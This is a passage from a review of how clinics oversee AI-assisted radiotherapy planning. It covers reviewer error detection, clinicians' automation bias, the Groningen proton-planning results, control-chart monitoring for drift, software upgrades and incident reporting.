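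Reviewers mostly notice the errors they are looking for. When Court and colleagues planted wrong safety margins, years of experience made no difference to who noticed them. One physicist began objecting to the margins only after someone had raised the subject. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught the errors. In the earlier hazard test by Nealon and colleagues, the radiation therapist who approved the flawed scans and a trainee oncologist who missed one of two planted errors both rated their confidence in having done the task correctly at five out of five.

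All of these tests measured how often reviewers caught mistakes. Little is known about how often ordinary review catches plans that contain no mistakes but are worse than they needed to be.

### Evidence of automation bias

The best direct evidence in radiotherapy comes from outlining. In online adaptive treatment, staff scan the patient again at each session, software carries the target outline over to the new scan, and a physician corrects it. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) had 13 physicians in Essen, Germany, correct outlines for bladder cancer without knowing which algorithm had made them. The researchers picked stretches of the outline where two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed the true position.

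The physicians corrected the outlines only partly, so the starting point still affected the result. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that began farther from the truth was still farther from it after correction. On average about 70% of the error remained, so an outline that started 10 mm off would end up about 7 mm off. The best physician left 43% of the error and the worst left all of it. Physicians with more than two years' experience did somewhat better than beginners.

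The physicians made larger corrections to the worse outlines, so they weren't just approving them without checking. Because none of them drew the target from scratch, it is hard to tell deference to the software from difficulty seeing the target on these scans. The affected pieces were small, typically 1.4% of the target, and with a 7 mm safety margin only 8% of them would still have received too little dose.

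In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists drew outlines for 15 patients by hand and later corrected AI outlines for the same patients. The overlap between their target outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. But for the target and rectum, the corrected outlines were generally no closer to an expert panel's outlines than the manual ones had been. The two oncologists may have agreed more because they started from the same AI outlines.

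As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment on automation bias in reviewing treatment plans themselves, such as one that gives reviewers the same flawed plan with and without telling them that AI made it. In Toronto, oncologists made the opposite mistake and passed over some better AI plans, though that reluctance faded as they got used to the system.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the nearest medical evidence, which comes from diagnosis. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product's would be, so the experiment shows that experts can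 be misled but not how often they are in practice. In another experiment, physicians did about equally badly with wrong advice whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. Some of this bias must therefore already exist when a physicist reviews a respected colleague's plan.

A smaller study in the same review may matter more for plan checks. Ten British readers looked at mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If reviewers of treatment plans behave similarly, a check that flags the jaw could make them less likely to notice an excessive dose to the oesophagus.

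*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is worrying for planning because a plan is harder to verify than an outline.

### Should planners adjust a plan that already passes?

If reviewers miss this much, planning could involve people more, so that they know each plan better, or less, so that they save their attention for difficult cases. In *Parallel/Opposed*, Carlos Cardenas of the University of Alabama at Birmingham and Joseph Harms of Washington University in St. Louis debated whether automated planning systems should be designed to minimise human intervention.

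Cardenas argued for letting most cases run to the end without manual changes, because human planners vary even when they all get the same instructions. Each time a planner adjusts the weights by hand, the result again depends on which planner did it. Cardenas would have a department decide on its priorities once and build them into templates and scorecards. People would still prescribe, handle the exceptions and approve every plan. Cardenas cites a study by Scaggion and colleagues in which seven planners each planned treatment for 15 prostate patients with and without knowledge-based software. The software roughly halved the spread in plan quality.

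He also bases his argument on staff shortages and treatment delays. About 11% of American dosimetrist posts were vacant in one national survey, and in a large meta-analysis each four-week delay in radiotherapy for head-and-neck cancer was associated with a 9% higher risk of death. He responds to the complaint that automated plans are hard to modify by arguing that a system whose plans often need modifying is badly designed.

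Harms replies that planners who only receive finished plans never learn how the system fails, and they throw bad plans away because they can't repair them. He also argues that someone looking for improvements will examine a plan more closely than someone who only has to sign it. A template may also miss a patient's particular needs. For example, sparing the lungs may matter more than usual in a patient with interstitial lung disease. Harms wants automation to "raise the floor for plan quality, not set the ceiling". At his previous hospital, RapidPlan alone produced plans about as good as manual ones, and better ones when planners intervened during optimisation.

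Harms and Cardenas agree that no system should work unsupervised, that manual plans vary too much, and that automation can reduce the variation. They disagree about whether a planner should keep working on a plan that already meets its goals. In the breast-cancer study by Bakx and colleagues, dosimetrists adjusted 35% of the AI plans that had met every goal. Harms sees these adjustments as clinical judgement, while Cardenas sees them as rework that brings back variation. Settling the disagreement would require comparing the plans before and after the adjustments.

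Neither side's evidence supports its claim very well. Scaggion's planners still made the plans themselves with the software's help, so the smaller spread doesn't show that leaving them out would be better. Harms gives no measurement of how much planners learn from working with a system. The physicists in the checklist study already knew the Radiation Planning Assistant and still missed a third of the errors when they worked without a checklist, although knowing a system is different from having adjusted its plans for months.

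A clinic could test the disagreement between Cardenas and Harms with a fairly simple trial. It would randomly send passing plans either straight to the oncologist or to a planner who would spend 15 minutes improving them, and physicians who didn't know which was which would compare the results. If the adjusted plans were no better, or differed more from planner to planner, Cardenas would be right about tuning. To test Harms's claim about learning, the clinic could assign some planners to each way of working for six months and then plant errors in the plans that both groups review.

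Until then, Cardenas makes the stronger argument for common tumours in clinics with a good plan-quality check. But such checks miss some plans that could be improved, so it seems unwise to bar planners entirely from working on plans that pass.

### Who reviews, and which plans get the most time

Giving reviewers different tasks makes more sense than having two people do the same review. Two physicists who each find 67% of errors independently would together find 89%. But if neither thinks to check which CT scan the plan uses, the second review doubles the work without helping to catch that error. Physicists are good at spotting wrong prescriptions but did badly with outlines, so an oncologist should check the outlines.

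Software can take over only part of the physicist's review. Gopan and colleagues estimated in 2016 that plan-checking programs could have detected 29% of the errors in their own institution's database and 64% of those in an international one.

A checklist is the easiest improvement to make. Nealon and colleagues' first version had 90 items, which most of the physicists found too long, so the researchers cut it to 18 items about the automated system's own failures. Reviewers said that using a checklist took no extra time. The evidence that it helps is modest. The physicists always used the checklist in their second round, when they'd had practice, and the randomised comparison among trainees was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A clinic still loses little by adopting one, as long as it adapts the items to its own system. It shouldn't rely on the manual to warn reviewers about these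 failures, since only 29% of the trainees had gone through all the training material.

Every plan needs a physics check, so clinics are choosing how thorough to make the rest of the review. According to *Validation of a Novel Data-Driven Algorithm to Detect Atypical Prescriptions*, physicians at chart rounds spend about 2.7 minutes on each patient, or seven if the case needs discussion. At 2.7 minutes each, 40 patients take 108 minutes. In that time, physicians could spend seven minutes on each of 11 patients and about one minute on each of the other 29.

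The 11 should include plans flagged by the automatic checks, patients with unusual anatomy, and a few unflagged plans drawn at random. Talcott and colleagues suggest shorter meetings and regularly planting plans that contain deliberate errors. No one has tested whether sorting patients by flags would raise the detection rate, and if the automatic checks are poor, the worst plans could be among those that get only one minute of review.

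### What the reviewer sees first

Many clinicians want AI to explain its results, but explanations may not make them better reviewers. Sánchez points out that the usual methods produce an approximation after the fact, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones. An estimate of the achievable dose or a second plan for the same patient is probably more useful, because the reviewer can compare it with the treatment plan organ by organ.

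Clinics can also show reviewers where the model is uncertain. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), three oncologists corrected prostate outlines 14 to 33% faster when they saw a map of these areas, while a fourth reported no change. The three may simply have been quicker the second time, and speed doesn't show that they corrected the right places.

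Heising, Verhaegen and colleagues (2025) worked with medical physicists and the manufacturer Varian to design a screen for a tool that detects errors during treatment (*Toward a human-centric co-design methodology*). The screen first shows a short list of whether each session passed and how certain the AI is, and users can click for details. When certainty is low, the physicist has to investigate by hand. Four users liked the mock-up, but nobody measured whether it helped them find more errors.

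A reviewer could also commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to follow the AI's advice in general, including when it was wrong, and found the tool less useful. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of physicians diagnosing test cases, found no significant overall difference between those who saw the AI's opinion first (85%) and those who saw it second (82%), though the first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it was usually the right choice in that trial. Committing first probably helps most when the AI is wrong and does some harm when it is right.

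Before opening the plan, the oncologist could write down the dose they expect for the two or three organs that matter most, and anything unusual about the patient. An oncologist who has written 22 Gy for a parotid gland will at least ask why the plan gives it 30 Gy, even though 30 Gy meets the limit. The note would take perhaps two minutes, and if the oncologist wrote it before planning started, the planner would also learn about the diseased lungs in Harms's example. No one seems to have tested this in treatment planning, but it would be easy to try.

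The weak point is that oncologists may not know what is achievable. In the study by Gronberg and colleagues, they rarely even agreed on which organs needed more sparing. The clinic should therefore still show the automatic estimate, but only after the oncologist has reviewed the plan, so that unflagged organs are also examined carefully. Since people tend to dismiss advice that comes late, the clinic could ask for a one-line reason whenever someone overrules a flag.

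### Keeping planners' skills

The only direct evidence Sánchez found of lost skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The comparison covered only the three months before and after, and a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop. Planning skills may be more vulnerable, because endoscopists still perform every examination, while planners may stop making plans.

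The loss of skill would matter most in difficult cases. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) makes this point about outlining, where the software is most likely to fail in complex cases. Kovalchuk and colleagues report the view that planners' skills are most at risk when planners use automated systems passively, without trying to understand them.

A clinic could have each planner make one difficult plan a month by hand before seeing the AI version. This takes each planner a few hours, and the right amount of practice is a guess. It gives planners the experience that Harms wants, and comparing the two plans also shows what the AI system and the plan-quality check have missed.

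Reviewers also need practice. In *Intentional creation of suboptimal, realistic dose distributions*, Gay, Gronberg and colleagues developed ways to worsen a good dose distribution by a chosen amount in a chosen place, and experienced clinicians found the results realistic. They propose using these distributions to teach trainee oncologists, who rarely see enough poor plans to learn from. A department without such software could keep a folder of its own rejected plans and mix a few into each month's reviews.

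## Monitoring the system in routine use

While a clinic is testing an AI planner, it can compare each AI plan with one a person made for the same patient. After adoption, staff stop making the second plan, because the clinic bought the system to save that work, and there is then nothing to compare the AI plans with. Radiology has the same problem. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that once radiologists stop reading certain images, nobody can audit the software against their readings, and suggests that they keep reading a random sample.

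The comparison still matters after adoption because a system that passed its tests can become less suitable over time, which is called drift. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* lists changes in protocols, guidelines, technology and input data among its causes, and Zhu and colleagues warn that planning models that aren't updated are vulnerable to it. Suppose a clinic buys a treatment machine that can spare organs better. A model trained on plans for the old machine will keep producing plans with the old doses, and those plans will still meet every limit. Warnings about individual unusual patients won't catch the problem, since each patient looks ordinary.

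### AI planning in Groningen

Van Bruggen and colleagues describe how the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands dealt with the missing comparison. Between March 2023 and June 2025, the hospital used AI to plan proton therapy for 78 patients with cancer of the oropharynx. A U-Net trained on 60 earlier patients predicted the dose, and dose mimicking then took about 30 minutes. How deep protons travel depends on the tissue they pass through, so the optimiser also had to allow for a 3 mm error in position and a 3% error in tissue density.

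The hospital then applied four safeguards. A planner spent about two hours trying to improve each plan by adding objectives or changing their weights. A separate tool estimated the dose to each organ by linear regression, based on how much of the organ overlapped the targets, and the planner tried to match or beat the estimate. An oncologist, a planner and a physicist reviewed the resulting plan slice by slice. For every fifth patient, 16 in all, a planner also made a blinded plan entirely by hand.

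The reviewers accepted all 78 adjusted plans, and the hospital used them to treat the patients. The table shows the results of the two hours of adjustment.

| | AI plan before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Met the coverage goal for the main target | 71 of 78 | 73 of 78 |
| Met the coverage goal for the preventive lymph-node target | 61 of 78 | 69 of 78 |
| Estimated risk of moderate or worse dry mouth | 37.9% | 37.6% |
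| Estimated risk of moderate or worse swallowing problems | 15.9% | 15.5% |

The goal was for at least 98% of each target to receive 94% of its prescribed dose, even allowing for errors in position and density. Ten patients' final plans still missed this goal, reaching 97.5 to 97.9%, and four of them missed it for both targets. The reductions in risk were statistically significant but tiny. The adjustments would spare about one patient in 330 from dry mouth.

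In the 16 patients with both kinds of plan, the mean parotid dose was 15.8 Gy with the adjusted AI plans and 16.9 Gy with the manual ones. (Proton doses include a factor of 1.1 for their stronger biological effect.) The maximum dose to the spinal cord was also lower with the AI plans, at 30.3 Gy compared with 33.2 Gy. But the manual plans met every goal for all 16 patients and the AI plans for only 14, so in two patients the AI plans may have spared these organs partly by covering the target less well. Because planners had adjusted the AI plans, the comparison also doesn't show how good those plans were before adjustment.

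### What one hospital can show

None of the 78 plans was rejected, but the true rejection rate could still be nearly 4%. That figure applies only to adjusted plans for one type of cancer and one prescription, judged by one hospital's staff. In an earlier prospective study of the same method, 13 of 15 plans were acceptable. Before the 28-month period began, the team changed the settings to cover the lymph-node target better and added three organs that the first version had left out.

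The hospital used all its safeguards together, so the study can't show which mattered. The regression tool's estimates correlated almost perfectly with the planned doses (0.96 to 1.00), but this is weak evidence that the tool would catch a poor plan. Planners were aiming for its estimates, and an organ that overlaps the target more will receive more dose in almost any plan. The planned doses also seem to have been 2 to 17% below the estimates, depending on the organ. If the tool estimates 24 Gy for a gland that could receive 20 Gy, a plan that gives it 23 Gy looks good. Van Bruggen and colleagues don't report how often the tool or the meeting made someone change a plan, which would be more informative.

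The hospital had considered 99 patients for AI planning and left out 21. Ten had no data-sharing approval, five came when no planner trained on the system was available, and two came when the hospital lacked a licence. Only four had difficult anatomy or other complications, such as dental fillings, for which staff chose to plan by hand. The results therefore provide little evidence about patients like those four. Even with a working AI planning system, the hospital had to plan about a fifth of these patients another way.

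Nearly all the safeguards take staff time. Adjusting 78 plans at two hours each takes 156 hours. A manual plan takes one to two days, so the 16 comparison plans took 16 to 32 days of planners' work. Three professionals also reviewed every patient's plan. Two hours of adjustment is still much less work than making a plan manually.

Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest that many patients could be treated with the unadjusted plan. If planners had adjusted only the plans that missed a coverage goal, they would have worked on 17 to 24 of the 78 plans and saved at least 108 hours. The other patients would have missed some very small reductions in risk.

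The team also suggests making a manual plan for only every tenth patient as trust grows. This adds risk in a small programme. Groningen made one comparison plan about every seven or eight weeks, and halving that rate would leave about three and a half months between comparisons. A clinic that reduces the number should at least choose the patients at random, so that nobody knows in advance which AI plans will be compared with manual ones.

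### What to record for every patient

A clinic can get much of the information it needs for monitoring from routine work, if it saves it. For each patient, it should record which versions of the model and planning software made the plan, or why staff did not use the system. It should save the main target and organ doses from both the unedited AI plan and the approved plan, along with any edits or rejections, the reasons for them, and any flags from the automatic checks.

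If the share of plans that reviewers edit falls from 15% to 5%, the plans may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Comparing the doses in the unedited plans with an independent estimate of what is achievable helps to distinguish the two. If the doses are no closer to that estimate than before, the reviewers have probably become less careful.

Recording how often staff use the system is also useful. Groningen planned treatment for 51 patients with one version of its software and 27 with the next. The upgrade came halfway through the 28 months, so use fell by almost half, and the reason isn't given in the study. There may have been fewer suitable patients, but a clinic would want to know if planners were avoiding the system.

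### A control chart, worked through

Results vary from month to month even when nothing is wrong. A control chart shows how much variation to expect and flags any result outside that range. Factories have long used such charts. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes how the same approach can separate ordinary variation from variation with a special cause, such as a change in the patient population.

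Suppose that reviewers normally edit 15% of AI plans and that the clinic counts edits in batches of 50. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

$$p + 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.15 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{50}} \approx 0.30$$

Fifteen edited plans, or 30%, are just within the limit, and 16 trigger an alarm. The clinic could set the limit at two standard deviations, which would make the chart more sensitive but produce more false alarms.

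| Limit | Edited plans that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm per batch | Chance that a batch raises an alarm if the edit rate has doubled to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 16 or more | 0.2% | 43% |
| Two standard deviations | 13 or more | 3% | 78% |

A clinic that plans 200 patients a year with AI fills a batch every three months. With the three-deviation limit, it would need an average of 2.3 batches, or about seven months, to detect that the edit rate had doubled. The chart would rarely detect a smaller increase, such as a rise to 20%, which would trigger an alarm in only about one batch in 32.

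This example has no useful lower limit, because three standard deviations below 15% is just under zero. But if the edit rate is still 15%, the chance of a batch with no edits is only about one in 3,400. After such a batch, the clinic should check whether anyone is still reviewing the plans properly.

Counting edits takes too long in a small programme. At its average rate, Groningen would have needed about 18 months to fill one batch. Comparing doses gives more information per patient. If, for example, the AI plans' mean parotid doses match an independent estimate on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 Gy, the three-standard-deviation limit is 4.5 Gy for a single patient but only about 1 Gy ($4.5/\sqrt{20}$) for the average of 20 patients. The clinic could detect a general worsening of 1 or 2 Gy that no reviewer would notice in a single plan.

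A chart shows only that something has changed, and staff still have to find the cause. Its baseline is also the clinic's own early results, so if the system gave the parotids too much dose from the start, the chart will look steady.

### Control charts in Eindhoven

The Catharina Hospital, which also plans with AI, has tried this approach on AI contouring. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that saves the outlines straight after the AI draws them and again after the oncologist approves the plan, then measures the changes staff made to each outline. Staff don't have to do anything extra during planning, and the files take up about 3 MB per patient.

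In the first six months, the program compared 3,093 outlines from 545 cases. It used limits of about two standard deviations and flagged an outline when at least three of four measures fell outside them. It also looked for nine results in a row on the same side of the average, which suggests a sudden shift, and for six in a row that steadily rose or steadily fell, which suggests a gradual drift.

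The program flagged 93 outlines, or three to four a week. Staff investigated each one and found that 12 were human errors. The program also reported 16 shifts and one drift. Four of the shifts involved the humerus, the upper arm bone, and came after the hospital upgraded its planning software from RayStation 12A to 2024B. Staff had noticed in their daily work that the software was outlining this bone less well. The other 12 shifts were temporary, and many may have been due to chance. Even if nothing changes, a run of nine or more on one side begins about once in every 512 results, so 3,093 outlines would produce about six such runs on a single measure.

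Van Acht and colleagues have not measured what share of real problems their system catches. They set limits for any structure with more than ten results, although they cite a recommendation of 300 results for charts of this kind. RaySearch, which makes RayStation, gave the lead researcher a grant. The program is freely available and doesn't depend on a particular planning system.

The team names AI planning as the next step, which would mean saving the dose-volume histograms of both the AI plan and the approved plan. Control charts have been used for longer elsewhere in radiotherapy. *Quality management of head and neck patient treatments using statistical process control* (Sandford, Steel and colleagues, 2024) applied them to 12 years of data on how accurately staff had positioned patients, and found the charts sensitive to changes in the process.

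### Upgrades and other changes

A chart can reveal a bad upgrade only after the clinic has planned patients with it. To find the fault earlier, the clinic can keep a fixed set of perhaps 20 old cases from its initial tests, with their scans, outlines and prescriptions, and run them through each new version before releasing it for clinical use. In Eindhoven, a few old scans that included the upper arm would probably have revealed the humerus problem before the upgrade affected anyone.

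The results from the old version are the reference. Some optimisers return slightly different plans each time, so the clinic should first run the old version twice and set its tolerance a little wider than the difference between the two runs. It can then look at every case in which an organ dose or the target coverage changed by more than the tolerance. Once somebody has written a script, the computer can do most of the work overnight. The clinic still needs the charts as well, because fixed cases won't show a change in the patients or in how staff outline them.

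Groningen's upgrade shows how little evidence a clinic may otherwise have about how a new software version affects its plans. The new version of RayStation required new settings for both the dose prediction and the dose mimicking. If one in five patients also had a manual plan, only about five of the 27 patients planned with the new version would have had one for comparison. The main results combine both versions, so they don't show whether the plans got better or worse after the upgrade.

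The clinic also needs a written list of the changes that require a rerun. It should include new planning models and new contouring software, which can alter the plans just as much because it changes the outlines the model receives. It should also include new scanners and scan settings, prescriptions, outlining guidelines and treatment machines. One named person should approve each change and record the date, so that anyone who later sees a shift on a chart can check what changed that week. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause of a shift easier to find.

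If the new version passes, the clinic may need to calculate new control limits. It should do so only after a change that it understands and has accepted, because otherwise it could start treating an unexplained fall in quality as normal. The vendor contract should require notice of every model change and let the clinic keep the old version until testing is finished.

### When the software is unavailable

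A clinic that relies on AI planning needs another way to make plans when the AI can't be used. Patients already in treatment can usually continue with their approved plans, but new patients and those who need a new plan can't wait indefinitely. At Groningen's rates, a planner who adjusts four AI plans in a working day could make at most one by hand. A hospital that had cut its planning staff to match the faster rate would have a backlog within days.

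The clinic should therefore decide in advance which patients it would plan first and whether a neighbouring hospital could help. It also needs up-to-date manual templates and enough staff who still know how to use them. Making one ordinary day's treatment plans without the system each year would show whether these arrangements work. Losing one person can have the same effect as a software failure, as happened in Groningen when five patients came while no trained planner was available.

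When a vendor leaves the market, as Mirada did, clinics usually get more warning than they would of a server failure, but the loss is permanent. Switching to another product is easier if the clinic keeps its test cases, plans and monitoring records in standard formats that competing products can read. It can then run the same cases through the replacement and compare the results directly.

### How often clinics audit

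No one seems to have counted how many clinics audit their AI planning after adopting it. The nearest evidence comes from *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, which covers 626 patients in eight NHS departments. Six departments supplied data on AI contouring, and only two of these reported an audit after adoption.

The study found a delay in reviewing outlines that the others might have missed. AI outlined the organs on the same day, whereas manual outlining took a median of three days. But reviewing the outlines took a median of three days with AI and one day without it, partly because departments had booked review sessions in advance at fixed times. Patients waited a median of 17 days from scan to first treatment with AI and 15 without, which was not a significant difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. A department that had measured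 its own delays could have moved the review sessions.

Reviewers left 16% of 396 sets of AI outlines unchanged, made minor edits to 64% and made moderate or major edits to 20%. A department that doesn't record its edits won't know how often its own AI outlines need moderate or major edits, or whether that share is rising. The researchers acknowledge that audits take sustained time and money, which departments may not have when short-term funding pays for the software.

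Monitoring is not much better in radiology, which has used AI on a large scale for longer. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring there as often manual, reactive and improvised. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report on monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into use. They note that few others have published practical experience.

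Clinics in the European Union may soon have to monitor their AI planning systems, because the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to do so and to keep the systems' automatic logs. Van Acht and colleagues argue that suppliers should provide the monitoring tools, because each hospital would need a lot of time to build and maintain its own. This seems right for the software, but the hospital would still have to investigate the alarms.

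### What the national incident systems show

National incident systems could reveal faults that are too rare for one clinic to notice, but so far they contain almost no visible information about automated planning. The UK Health Security Agency's *Biennial radiotherapy event data analysis and learning report number 9* (2026) analyses 25,831 voluntary reports from 2024 and 2025. Staff classified 710 (2.7%) as mainly problems with generating a plan. Someone caught 293 of these before they could affect treatment, and another 294 were breaches of procedure that didn't directly affect it. The agency reports no findings about AI or automated planning.

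In the United States, the main voluntary incident-reporting system is RO-ILS, which had received about 46,000 reports by July 2025. ASTRO's *RO-ILS Education* lists the 22 case studies and nine themed reports drawn from the system, and none of their titles mentions AI or automated planning. One case study concerns a different kind of automation, software that aligned a patient to the wrong vertebra.

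This lack of reports is poor evidence that automated planning is safe. Few clinics use it, and reporting habits vary widely, with British providers submitting between 12 and 2,242 reports each over the two years. The British codes also make incidents involving automated planning hard to find. The *National patient safety radiotherapy event taxonomy* mentions AI under configuring and commissioning new equipment and preparing its data files, and automatic contouring under outlining, but it has no code for a plan made by software. It also calls for a separate report for each patient affected, so a planning model fault that affected 30 patients could appear as 30 unconnected planning errors.

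Some harm would go unreported even with better codes. The British scheme defines an event as an unintended departure from what is correct under the local protocol, so a plan that gives an organ unnecessary dose but stays within the protocol's limits would not count as one. Incident systems are better suited to wrong prescriptions, lost data and software failures. For these, a code for automated plans and a field for the software version would let analysts connect cases from different hospitals. Until such a code exists, clinics can note in the free text that the plan was automated and which software version was used. They can also send the same report to the manufacturer, which can find out whether other customers have the same fault.
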